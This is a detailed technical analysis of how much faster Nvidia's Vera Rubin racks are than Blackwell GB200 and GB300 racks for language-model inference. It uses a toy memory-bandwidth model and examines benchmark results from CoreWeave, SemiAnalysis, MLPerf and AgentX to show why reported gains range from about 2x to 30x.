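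- Each user has 1 GB of KV cache. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give 70 KB per token for DeepSeek-V3, whose design Kimi K2 follows closely. For 32,000 tokens that comes to 2.2 GB at 16 bits or 1.1 GB at 8 bits.
- Memory bandwidth is 8 TB/s for GB200 and, for Rubin, the 22 TB/s that Nvidia announced in January.
- Each step produces one token per user, without speculative decoding.

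At 150 tokens per second, a step lasts 6.7 ms. The delay takes 4 ms, which leaves 2.7 ms for reading memory. In that time the GB200 GPU can read 21 GB, which covers the 14 GB of weights and the caches of seven users. The Rubin GPU can read nearly 59 GB, which covers the same weights and the caches of 44 users. Rubin has 2.75 times the bandwidth but serves six times as many users, because the weights take up most of what GB200 can read and only a quarter of what Rubin can.

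The last two columns repeat the calculation with Rubin's current specification of 19.2 TB/s.

| Tokens per second per user | Step time | GB200 users per GPU | Rubin users, 22 TB/s | Ratio | Rubin users, 19.2 TB/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 114 | 274 | 2.4 | 274 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 ms | 34 | 118 | 3.5 | 101 | 3.0 |
| 150 | 6.7 ms | 7 | 44 | 6.3 | 37 | 5.3 |
| 170 | 5.9 ms | 1 | 27 | 27 | 22 | 22 |

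In the first row, memory capacity limits Rubin more than bandwidth does. Its 288 GB hold the weights and 274 caches, but at 22 TB/s it could read 338 caches in the step. It therefore finishes the step early, so its users actually get 58 tokens per second, which raises its advantage in total tokens to 2.8x.

Caches make up almost 90% of what GB200 reads at 50 tokens per second. This fits the finding in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) that cache reading is nearly always the bottleneck when contexts are long. At 150 tokens per second, GB200 serves few users at once, and weights make up two-thirds of what it reads.

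### Why the ratio has no upper limit

Multiplying the number of users by the speed gives the tokens each GPU produces per second. With these inputs, and as long as memory isn't full, the result is a straight line for each chip:

- GB200: 8,000 − 46 × speed
- Rubin: 22,000 − 102 × speed

GB200's throughput line reaches zero at 174 tokens per second per user and Rubin's at 216, so the ratio of Rubin's throughput to GB200's grows without bound as the speed approaches 174. The ratio passes ten at 162 tokens per second, where GB200 serves about three users per GPU and produces less than a tenth of what it does at 50. It reaches 19, the gain needed for a tenfold cut in cost, at about 168.

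Near that limit, the ratio depends only weakly on how good the new chip is. Lowering Rubin's bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s moves the tenfold point from 162 to 165 tokens per second. Even a chip with 13 TB/s, about 60% more than GB200, would serve ten times as many users as GB200 at 170 tokens per second. This may be why Nvidia could lower the bandwidth specification without changing the tenfold claim. An "up to" figure of this kind mainly shows where the older rack reaches its speed limit, and is a poor guide to how much cheaper the average token has become.

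The gap between the two lines looks much smaller as a difference in speed at the same throughput. GB200 produces 1,100 tokens per second per GPU at 150 tokens per second per user, and Rubin produces the same 1,100 at 205 tokens per second per user. That is 1.4 times the speed, whereas at the same speed Rubin has six times the throughput. Erdil's estimates for the V100, A100 and H100 are similar, with each new generation raising the speed available at a fixed cost per token by around 25%.

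Real systems also have speed limits. At 200 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro as $5.92 per million tokens on the GB200 rack and $2.10 on the GB300 rack, and lists AMD's MI355X as unable to reach that speed. The two Nvidia racks would come out equal in the toy model because they have the same memory bandwidth, so compute or software must explain the difference. Nvidia's newer claim of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 was also measured near a limit, at 160 tokens per second per user. The Blackwell rack stayed below 180 in that test, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*.

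### Where the toy model is too simple

With only one user on each of 36 GPUs, some of an MoE model's experts have no tokens to process, so the GPUs can skip reading those experts' weights. If Kimi K2's routing is random, the GPUs would read only about half of the experts in such a step, according to Erdil's formula. GB200 could then serve two users at 170 tokens per second, and the ratio would be about 13 instead of 27. GB200 would still reach a limit, but at a higher speed and more gradually.

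The toy model may overstate Rubin's advantage at low speeds. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its KV cache, which makes the GPU do more arithmetic for each earlier token it attends to. Erdil warns that with long inputs this can make arithmetic the bottleneck in decode. If an operator runs that arithmetic in 16 bits, where Rubin's compute is only 1.6 times Blackwell's, the advantage at 50 tokens per second could fall below the ratio in the table.

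The result is most sensitive to the fixed delay. If engineers cut Rubin's delay from 4 ms to 3 ms, it could serve 66 users at 150 tokens per second, and the ratio would rise from six to nine. If GB200 got the same improvement, it would serve 15 users and the ratio would be about four. Ibarra and colleagues describe a Rubin feature that reduces the messages GPUs exchange when they send each other data, so some advantage in delay is plausible. But SemiAnalysis says that the time a GPU waits for its memory to respond has not improved between generations.

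Software can also raise a Blackwell GPU's top speed. TileRT, a program that runs a whole model as one continuous GPU job instead of thousands of short ones, reached 340 tokens per second on a server with eight B200 GPUs. The best GB300 rack result for the same model was 181. TileRT can serve only one user per server, which makes its tokens very expensive. Still, because software can change the top speed, a ratio taken near it goes out of date quickly, and Nvidia didn't give the software version for its baseline.

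### The case for comparing at high speed

Nvidia argues that the fast end of the curve is the part that matters. An agent works in steps, each using the output of the one before, so adding racks lets an operator run more agents but doesn't make any one of them finish sooner. An agent writing 100,000 tokens in sequence needs 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 11 minutes at 150. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* says that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, citing data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. People also can't read much faster than a chatbot already writes, but software can, and Nvidia expects most tokens to come from AI systems interacting with each other.

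From this point of view, a large ratio near the old limit shows that a service once too expensive to sell no longer is. The toy model supports this argument. At 150 tokens per second per user, a Rubin GPU produces 5,600 to 6,700 tokens per second in total, depending on which bandwidth figure is right. That is about what a GB200 GPU produces at 50 tokens per second per user (5,700). After allowing for Rubin's higher hourly cost, a GB200 operator who tripled the speed by moving to Rubin would pay up to twice as much per token, compared with five times as much for tripling it on GB200.

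Anthropic's pricing also suggests that customers want the speed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that the company launched a "fast mode" that runs the same model at 2.5 times the speed for up to six times the standard price. On recorded coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, none of the four systems for which SemiAnalysis has results, including the GB300 rack, reaches 200 tokens per second per user. A buyer who needs that speed has a reason to consider Rubin, whatever Rubin's advantage is at 50 tokens per second.

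Erdil compared the speeds and prices of commercial services in 2024 and found that they fitted his model if a token's value to the customer rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Under that rule, customers get the most for their money at 130 tokens per second per user on the toy GB200 and 162 on Rubin. At those speeds, Rubin would produce 2.75 times as many tokens per GPU, each 24% faster, and its output would be worth about five times as much, or just over four times at the current bandwidth. The gain is less than tenfold even with speed valued this heavily and Rubin's higher hourly cost left out.

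Nvidia's argument is weak where it assumes that agents need high speed, because many agents work while nobody is waiting. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard mode for long autonomous runs and jobs where cost matters. An operator with a thousand background agents can run them side by side at low speed, which makes each token cheaper.

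### Which workloads run at which speed

Batch jobs, such as summarising an archive overnight, belong at the slow end because no user is waiting. The operator can fill the memory with requests and accept the resulting speed. Assuming 190 GB of memory for GB200, the toy model gives 176 simultaneous requests at 36 tokens per second each on GB200, and 274 at 53 to 58 on Rubin. Rubin therefore produces 2.3x to 2.5x as many total tokens per second. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation states that the feature is unavailable for batch requests.

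Ordinary chat and everyday coding run at around 50 tokens per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5 in standard mode. Long autonomous coding runs can also use standard mode. At these speeds, the toy ratio is between 2.4 and 3.

A fast mode at 2.5 times the speed of Opus 5 would deliver about 130 tokens per second. Ibarra and colleagues imply about 100, since they describe 150 as about 50% faster than today's fast modes. Between those speeds, the toy ratio is 3 to 4.5. It gets close to ten only for services faster than the current fast modes, such as agents that a programmer watches as they work, or voice assistants that listen and speak at the same time. Nvidia suggests adding its Groq 3 LPX racks for the fastest and most expensive of these services.

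These ratios show the shape of the curve and are not forecasts. Speculative decoding lets real racks reach higher speeds than the toy model allows, which stretches the whole curve to the right.

For a buyer, the useful number is an average over all the tokens it sells. If an operator sells 80% of its tokens at about 50 tokens per second and 20% at 150, the faster 20% uses more than half its GPU hours on GB200. Moving everything to Rubin at its current bandwidth would cut total GPU hours by a factor of 3.5 and cost by a factor of about 1.8.

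## What inference tests have measured since July 2026

In tests on real racks, Rubin's lead over Blackwell ranges from about 2x to 30x. The low results come from single questions at ordinary speeds, and the 30x result comes from long coding sessions at a speed the Blackwell rack can barely reach. Outsiders designed most of the workloads, but all the Rubin measurements come from Nvidia or its customer CoreWeave.

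### CoreWeave's tenfold gain on DeepSeek R1

CoreWeave published the first measurements of Vera Rubin on 22 July. It ran DeepSeek R1, an MoE reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on a Vera Rubin rack and a GB200 rack. The Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200 rack at the same interactivity. CoreWeave didn't specify that interactivity in its post, but Ibarra and colleagues, who analysed the results for SemiAnalysis a day later, put it at about 150 tokens per second per user. Each request was a single exchange, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

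Both racks used NVFP4, speculative decoding, separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode, and a layout that spreads the experts over many GPUs. CoreWeave's result is easier to interpret than Nvidia's January projection, for which Nvidia didn't state most of these settings. But the result doesn't confirm the projection, because Nvidia specified a different model and much longer texts.

The Rubin rack was an engineering sample from Dell with no network connection to other racks. The missing connection shouldn't have affected a job that fits in one rack, and tests on a pre-production machine with new software are more likely to understate Rubin's performance than to overstate it. Ibarra and colleagues did not verify CoreWeave's data.

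Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their Blackwell results using CoreWeave's method before they could compare the two sets of data. CoreWeave counted only output tokens but divided them by the power of all the GPUs, including those doing prefill. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark suite, normally divides by the power of the decode GPUs alone. If half the GPUs were doing prefill, the InferenceX method would show twice as many tokens per megawatt for the same run.

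They also found that the GB200 baseline dated from 2025. Blackwell's software has improved a lot since then, so the test compared a new rack with an old one running year-old software. Ibarra and colleagues partly defend this by arguing that Rubin's software is as immature now as GB200's was then. The test is therefore a reasonable comparison of two products at the same age, but a buyer choosing between the racks in 2026 will run 2026 software on either.

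### The same test against current Blackwell racks

Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's lead per megawatt over the GB300 rack, as the rack performed in July 2026, was close to 2x up to 100 tokens per second per user. The lead widened to about 4x near 200, narrowed, then jumped to 5.4x at 300. They attribute the jump to GB300 reaching the limit of its range at 300.

Vera Rubin's lead over the 2025 GB200 baseline started at just under 3x and peaked at about 10x, CoreWeave's headline figure, at 150 tokens per second per user. It fell back to 6x at around 200 tokens per second per user.

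The summary of SemiAnalysis's article says that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and five times the performance per dollar of GB200 "today". "GB200" must be a mistake for GB300, because the body of the article gives the same figures for Rubin against GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user, and says that GB200 cannot run above 250.

At 300 tokens per second per user, a megawatt of Rubin produces 96,446 tokens per second, enough for about 320 users, while a megawatt of GB300 serves about 60. Rubin is still some way from its limit at that speed, since at 350 tokens per second per user its output falls by only 27%, to 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt.

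Other tests report gains per GPU, so a comparison needs the power that each GPU uses. SemiAnalysis's figures allow an estimate:

- At 350 tokens per second per user, an hour of a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 and a million tokens cost $4.18, so each GPU produces about 237 tokens per second. At 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, that takes about 3.4 kW per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling.
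- At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin's fivefold lead per dollar over GB300 is about 7.6x per GPU, because an hour of Rubin costs 1.5 times as much. The lead per megawatt is 5.4x, so a Rubin GPU must use about 1.4 times the power of a GB300 GPU, which puts GB300 at about 2.4 kW.

Rubin's gain over GB300 is therefore about 1.4 times as large per GPU as per megawatt. The 2x gain per megawatt at low speeds becomes 2.8x per GPU, which is within the 2.4x to 3x that the toy model gave for 50 to 100 tokens per second. (The toy model used GB200, but GB300 has the same memory bandwidth.) At 300 tokens per second, Rubin serves about one user per GPU, while GB300 needs seven GPUs for each user.

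DeepSeek R1 was an old model by July, and Ibarra and colleagues would have preferred a newer one. They thought using R1 probably helped Blackwell, since Rubin's larger and faster memory should matter more for models with trillions of parameters and for agents with long histories. Nvidia's later tests used such workloads, and Rubin's multiples over Blackwell were higher.

### MLPerf Inference: from 1.95x to 3.7x per GPU

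MLCommons, an industry group, publishes the MLPerf Inference benchmarks. For each one it prescribes a model, a dataset and a minimum accuracy, and companies measure how fast their own systems run it. MLCommons released version 6.1, the first to include Vera Rubin, on 16 September. On its *MLPerf Benchmarks* page, Nvidia claims "up to 3.7x higher throughput than GB300 NVL72" in the Closed division, where all entrants must use the same model. Nvidia lists the numbers of three entries in the results but doesn't say which model or test produced the 3.7x.

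HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian trade report, gives a lower figure, with 72 Rubin GPUs running 95% faster than GB300, apparently on DeepSeek R1. The comparison must be between systems of equal size, although the same sentence mentions a 288-GPU configuration for GB300 and GB200. If 72 Rubin GPUs had been 95% faster than 288 older ones, the gain per GPU would be nearly eight times, more than twice the best result Nvidia claims from the whole round.

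Rubin's 1.95x gain per GPU over GB300 is below the 2.3x to 2.4x expected from its specifications, probably because its software is still new. The GB300 baseline was also hard to beat. Nvidia had good reason to tune its GB300 entries because they were competing with AMD's chips in the same round, and AMD led the DeepSeek R1 test with a cluster of 512 GPUs.

The 3.7x lead probably comes from a test with a strict speed requirement, since the lead grows with interactivity in SemiAnalysis's curves. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) notes that the round allowed speculative decoding in two "interactive" tests and that MLCommons' release contains no prices or energy figures. On the power estimate above, a lead of 1.95x per GPU is only about 1.4x per megawatt, and a lead of 3.7x per GPU is about 2.6x per megawatt.

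MLPerf labels each entry by whether customers can buy or rent the system. Systems labeled "preview" must be available by the next round. Vera Rubin did not become generally available on CoreWeave until October or on AWS until December, so the September entry was presumably a preview.

### AgentX and the 30x claim

At each step, an agent such as Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation so far. The input grows very long, but the model has already processed most of it.

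SemiAnalysis built a benchmark around this pattern and released it on 24 August. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a set of recorded coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context, which cost more than $3 million to assemble. A program replays each session turn by turn, keeping the original text lengths and the pauses while the agent's tools ran. The pauses matter because a system has to keep the session's KV cache somewhere during them. The benchmark varies the number of simultaneous sessions to plot throughput against speed.

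According to Quilici and colleagues, more than 95% of the input tokens can come from the cache. The median step in these sessions has 140,000 tokens of input. If the cache is intact, the GPUs need to process only 7,000 new tokens. If the system has discarded the cache to make room for other users, they must process all 140,000, which is 20 times the work. A rack can therefore slow down abruptly once it has more sessions than it can store. Rubin and GB300 have the same amount of GPU memory, but Ibarra and colleagues point out that the Vera CPUs have more memory, which can hold caches that the GPUs don't need immediately.

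On the day of the AgentX release, Nvidia announced its own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In those results, Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. The 30-fold gain was at 160 tokens per second per user, which is close to GB300's limit in this test. Measured per GPU instead of per megawatt, the gain would be about 42-fold.

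Nvidia's claim of a 35x lower cost per token is odd, because a Rubin GPU costs more per hour than a GB300 GPU. In SemiAnalysis's estimates, Rubin's lead per dollar is slightly smaller than its lead per megawatt, so a 30x gain per megawatt would lower the cost per token by about 28x. Nvidia must have assumed different costs or compared the racks at a different speed.

Both of Nvidia's August posts describe the measurements as pending review by SemiAnalysis, whose results at the launch of AgentX did not yet include Rubin. Quilici and colleagues expected to add it before the end of August and promised an update three to four weeks later. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) listed AgentX among the "independent benchmarks" on which Rubin leads and also named Artificial Analysis' AgentPerf, but it gave no figure for either and did not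 mention a review. The 30x figure remains Nvidia's own measurement on a public workload.

SemiAnalysis's review would do more than check the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis tests accuracy at every point on its curves, publishes the logs and mostly uses settings that any customer can copy. In its technical post, Nvidia correctly argues that because every system receives the same recorded traffic, differences between systems reflect the serving hardware and software, but it doesn't give the software versions or cache settings for its two racks.

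A test on a single server suggests how much such settings can matter. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 GPUs for eight hours, with 512 active coding sessions. Adding shared flash storage for old KV caches raised the server's output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. It also raised the share of successful requests with a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. Without that storage, 60% of the prefill work repeated work the GPUs had done earlier in the session. WEKA sells this kind of storage and had an interest in the result, but AgentX was designed to expose the same mechanism. If Nvidia's GB300 rack handled its caches less well than its Rubin rack, part of the 30x came from cache handling rather than the chip.

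### MLPerf Endpoints: 11x per kilowatt, 28x per GPU

In November, Nvidia submitted Vera Rubin to MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, a newer MLCommons test in which a program sends requests to a running service, as a customer would. The requests come from coding agents and business workflows. According to Nvidia (2026), the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. The test compares the model's tool calls with reference values, and a separate coding exam checks that the faster service hasn't made the model's answers worse.

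Nvidia's headline claim is that Vera Rubin delivers more than 10x the throughput per kilowatt of GB300 on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. A footnote gives the raw figures for one run on each system. The last four rows below are calculated from the others.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 | 18.7 |
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
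| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 1.7 |
| Simultaneous queries | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
| Average tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.90 |
| Wait for first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s | 2.0 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Power per GPU | 3.15 kW | 1.25 kW | 2.5 |
| Queries per GPU | 32 | 1 | 32 |

The 11x is correct based on Nvidia's figures. It is much smaller than the 28x per GPU because the footnote assigns each Rubin GPU 2.5 times as much power as each GB300 GPU.

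That power ratio looks wrong. Nvidia calls the figure "provisioned power" in the text and "operating power" in the footnote, and defines neither term. Provisioned power is what a data center must reserve for a machine, while operating power normally means what the machine draws while it works. Rubin's 3.15 kW per GPU is close to the 3.4 kW implied by SemiAnalysis's estimates, so it looks like provisioned power. GB300's 1.25 kW is about half of SemiAnalysis's 2.4 kW, and is below the maximum of about 1.4 kW for the GPU alone, without CPUs or cooling. Perhaps the GB300 system ran under a power limit, or Nvidia took GB300's figure from a measurement and Rubin's from a rating.

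Either way, the discrepancy makes Rubin's lead look smaller. At the power ratio of 1.4 from SemiAnalysis's figures, 28x per GPU would be 20x per kilowatt.

### Why the GB300 run looks weak

The GB300 result itself raises a bigger doubt, because one query per GPU is a very light load. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 TB at 4 bits, and 48 GB300 GPUs have 13.8 TB of memory. Even six copies of the model would leave about 100 GB for each query's cache, so something other than memory capacity must have kept GB300 from serving more users at the required speed.

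The minimum of 50 tokens per second is harder to meet than the same figure for an ordinary chat service because it refers to "end-to-end" interactivity. Nvidia defines this in its AgentX post as a request's output tokens divided by the whole time from submission to the last token. The usual measure counts time only from the first token. If an agent waits two seconds for a reply to begin and then receives 200 tokens at 100 per second, the usual measure gives 100 tokens per second, but the end-to-end figure is 50 because the whole request took four seconds. Prefill time therefore counts heavily for short replies to long inputs.

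Even so, Nvidia says in the AgentX post that a GB300 rack can stream Kimi K3 much faster than this, at roughly 215 tokens per second per user. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the figure suggests that configuration or software, as well as the chip, held back the GB300 submission to Endpoints. MLCommons has verified that the submitted run followed the rules, but not that it was the best a GB300 system could do.

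The way MLPerf Endpoints presents results may also enlarge the gap. MLCommons (2026) explains that submitters tune their system separately for each operating point, and that the charts join these points with steps. Unlike sloping lines, steps don't imply performance that nobody measured, but they give a system no credit for a run that just misses the required speed. Rubin's run was at 50.4 tokens per second, almost at the minimum, whereas GB300's was at 56.2. If GB300's next run had served 96 queries at an average of 49 tokens per second, its throughput would have been nearly twice as high, and Rubin's lead would have been about 6x instead of 11x. The footnote lists only one run per system, so a buyer would need to check the neighbouring GB300 runs on MLCommons' results site before relying on the 11x.

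Koparkar describes the comparison as "at the same response speed", but the 90th-percentile wait for the first token was 4.7 seconds on Rubin and 2.3 seconds on GB300. An operator that promised 90% of its users a first token within three seconds could use the GB300 settings but would have to send fewer queries to the Rubin system. Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing systems by "goodput", the number of requests per second that meet all such latency limits.

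The Rubin result was provisional when Nvidia published it, pending verification by MLCommons. Nexithon Technologies reports that MLCommons published a Vera Rubin result on 23 November, but doesn't name the model or say whether MLCommons had verified the result. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, that system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per request, and the 90th-percentile wait for a first token was over nine seconds. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per request. The 1,536-request run is consistent with the Kimi K3 system under a heavier load, since its throughput is 18% higher than in the run with 1,024 queries and its wait is twice as long, but this doesn't confirm the 11x figure.

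Nvidia also submitted results for two smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's post, the gain per kilowatt ranged from 5x to 10x across all three models, so Kimi K3 showed the largest gain. According to the same summary, end-to-end speed for each user was three to five times as high on Rubin with the same number of simultaneous queries.

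The gain in speed is in some ways more surprising than the gain in throughput. When both systems serve the same number of queries, the speed ratio doesn't grow just because the older one is close to its limit, so it should stay near the hardware gain. Rubin's bandwidth and 8-bit compute could explain a threefold gain, but hardly a fivefold one. Better software or cache handling on Rubin would have to account for the rest.

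### How 2x and 30x can both be right

Some of the spread comes from units, because MLPerf Inference compares throughput per GPU while the other tests compare it per megawatt or per kilowatt. Per megawatt, the results range more widely than the published figures, from about 1.4x in MLPerf Inference's DeepSeek R1 test to 30x in AgentX.

Within a single test, Vera Rubin's lead varies mostly with the operating point, meaning the speed required for each user. SemiAnalysis kept the model, text lengths and software constant, and the lead over GB300 still rose from 2x to 5.4x as the required speed rose from 100 to 300 tokens per second per user.

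Long sessions appear to widen Rubin's lead further. At 160 tokens per second per user, its lead per megawatt was between 2x and 4x with short texts and 30x in the coding sessions. The coding sessions used a larger model, so the two results don't isolate the effect of length. But a long context slows every step of decode, which lowers GB300's limit from about 300 tokens per second to under 180. A speed of 160 is therefore near GB300's limit in the coding sessions, but only in the middle of its range with short texts.

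The measured gain also depends heavily on the model. On AgentX, Nvidia found that GB300 produced up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the older H200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and roughly 80 times as many on Kimi K3. Blackwell, like Rubin, had large gains on agent workloads. Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a GB300 GPU has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for such work, with only 2.5 times the 8-bit compute. Part of that gain came from linking more GPUs together. Epoch AI estimated that a Blackwell Ultra chip does about 1.9 times as much in a group of 72 as in a group of eight. Rubin can't repeat that gain over GB300, because both racks join 72 GPUs.

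For ordinary chat, the best-supported figure is about 2x per megawatt over GB300. It rests on CoreWeave's unverified data for Rubin, but the hardware specifications suggest a similar gain. Overnight batch work may gain less, judging by the 1.95x per GPU in MLPerf Inference. A service that sells 200 tokens per second on short texts could expect about 4x. Operators of coding agents have good reason to expect more than 2x. How much more is uncertain, because Nvidia produced every result for such agents and the gain depends on how well GB300 was set up. The safest test is to replay a sample of their own sessions on both racks, with the same software and limit on waiting time.

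The table lists the results together. Figures marked "est." use the 1.4 ratio in power per GPU.

| Test | Model and workload | Baseline | Tokens/s per user | Gain per megawatt | Gain per GPU | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | GB200, 2025 software | about 150 | 10x | not given | Unverified, pre-production rack |
| Ibarra and colleagues, July, using CoreWeave's Rubin data | Same | GB300, July 2026 | up to 100 | about 2x | 2.8x est. | Rubin data unverified |
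| Same | Same | Same | about 200 | about 4x | 5.6x est. | Same |
| Same | Same | Same | 300 | 5.4x | 7.6x est. | Same |
| AgentX, run by Nvidia, August | DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded coding sessions | GB300 | 160 | up to 30x | 42x est. | Pending SemiAnalysis review when published |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, September | Apparently DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | not given | 1.4x est. | 1.95x | Press report of MLCommons' results |
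| MLPerf Inference v6.1, run by Nvidia, September | Best case, model not named | GB300 | not given | 2.6x est. | up to 3.7x | In MLCommons' results, Closed division |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, run by Nvidia, November | Kimi K3, coding and business agents | GB300 | at least 50, end to end | 11x (20x est. on SemiAnalysis's power figures) | 28x | Rubin provisional, GB300 verified |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, run by Nvidia, November | Range across three models | GB300 | not given | 5x to 10x | not given | Rubin provisional |

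## How software changes the comparison after launch, and how Blackwell's own launch claims held up

Nvidia reported that the GB200 rack's throughput per GPU on DeepSeek R1 rose by up to 2.8x between October 2025 and January 2026 on unchanged hardware. The requests had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the same lengths CoreWeave later used to test Rubin. A new chip's measured advantage over GB200 therefore depends heavily on which month's GB200 results are used as the baseline.

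### What improves after a chip ships

Some of the gain comes from better kernels. A GPU runs a model as a long sequence of kernels, and it sits idle whenever one has finished and the next isn't ready. Nvidia's engineers merged some kernels and let others start setting up before the previous one ends. They also sped up the exchange of tokens between GPUs by removing a temporary buffer on the receiving side.

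The other large gains come from how an operator arranges the work. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, describe three techniques.

The first is to run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. If they share GPUs, each long new input interrupts text generation for current users. Separate groups also let the operator adjust the ratio of prefill to decode. For 8,000-token inputs, a cheap, slow service might need four prefill groups for each decode group, and a fast one the reverse. The drawback is that the KV cache, about 500 MB per request for DeepSeek R1, has to move from one group to the other before decode can start.

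Operators can also spread the experts of an MoE model across more GPUs. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in each layer. If an operator with 64 GPUs runs eight copies of the model, each GPU holds 32 experts per layer. If all 64 GPUs share one copy, each GPU holds four, and each expert receives eight times as many tokens per step. Each GPU then reads far fewer weights for each token it produces and has more memory left for KV caches. But the GPUs must constantly exchange tokens, so the technique works best inside a rack with fast links.

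Multi-token prediction is a form of speculative decoding in which the model itself drafts the next few tokens, using extra output layers. On a GB300 rack running DeepSeek R1 at 150 tokens per second per user, it cut the cost of a million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11. This 21-fold reduction came from software alone, and is presumably so large because 150 tokens per second is close to the rack's speed limit without the technique. The benefit is smaller for large batches, which leave little spare compute for checking drafts. It is also smaller for MoE models than for dense ones, because the drafted tokens may need different experts, which requires reading more from memory.

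### Gains on unchanged Blackwell racks

Nvidia compared GB300 results from two rounds of MLPerf Inference, in September 2025 and April 2026. The April figure for GB200 comes from CoreWeave. The September figure is calculated from Nvidia's statement that GB300 was 45% faster than GB200. The offline test has no speed requirement. The server test for DeepSeek R1 requires at least 12.5 tokens per second per user.

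| System | Model and test | Period | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | DeepSeek R1, best point on the curve | October 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2.8x |
| GB200 | DeepSeek R1, MLPerf offline | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.8x |
| GB300 | DeepSeek R1, MLPerf offline | same | 1.7x |
| GB300 | DeepSeek R1, MLPerf server | same | 2.8x |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf offline | same | 1.2x |
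| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf server | same | 1.5x |

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it has no experts to spread, which may be why it gained less.

Gains also tend to be larger at high speeds. In February 2026, Nvidia claimed gains of up to 5x on GB200 in four months for "low-latency workloads", without giving a speed. Patel and colleagues found that GB200's maximum throughput, which it reaches at low speed, rose by 20% in a little over a month.

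The July analysis by Ibarra and colleagues gives Rubin's lead per dollar over GB200 with both 2025 and July 2026 software, which allows a rough check of Nvidia's "up to" figures. The hourly cost of GB200 is the same in both cases, so dividing the 2025 lead by the 2026 lead gives GB200's gain from software. At low speeds the lead fell from just over 2x to about 1.5x, implying a gain of about 1.4x. At 200 tokens per second per user it fell from 5x to 3x, implying a gain of 1.7x. At 150 it fell from nearly 8x to somewhere between 1.5x and 3x, implying a gain of at least 2.6x. Nvidia's figures look credible, but only for part of the speed range.

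The gains slow as a chip ages. Patel and colleagues found no change over four months on a single H200 server, which they attribute to Hopper's software already being close to the hardware's limit.

### Same age or same date

An analyst can fairly compare the two chips at the same age, each with its launch software, or on the same date, each with the best software available. The same-age comparison shows how much more early buyers of Rubin get than early buyers of Blackwell got, and it helps forecast how a new generation will develop. Anyone deciding what to buy or rent now needs the same-date comparison. CoreWeave's tenfold result is a same-age comparison because it used a 2025 baseline.

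MLPerf allows both comparisons on DeepSeek R1. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the September 2026 results, with Rubin's marked as previews. Dividing by the number of GPUs gives:

| Tokens per second per GPU | Offline | Server |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, September 2025 | 5,842 | 2,907 |
| GB300, April 2026 | 9,821 | 8,064 |
| GB300, September 2026, four racks | 9,393 | 7,042 |
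| Rubin, September 2026, one rack | 16,435 | 16,332 |
| Rubin ÷ GB300 at the same age | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Rubin ÷ best GB300 result of 2026 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

In the server test, Rubin's first entry led GB300's first entry by 5.6x. Software has since improved GB300's result by 2.8x, which leaves Rubin with a 2x lead. Comparing first entries slightly favors Rubin, because its entry could use a year of improvements in kernels and serving methods that weren't available for GB300's, and most of those improvements also run on GB300.

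The best GB300 results date from April, and the September GB300 entry had lower output per GPU. The September entry links four racks, but Nvidia puts the loss from linking them at only about 1%, so that does not explain the difference. Rubin's lead over the September entry is 1.75x offline and 2.3x in the server test. The Hungarian trade press reported 1.95x, which falls between the two.

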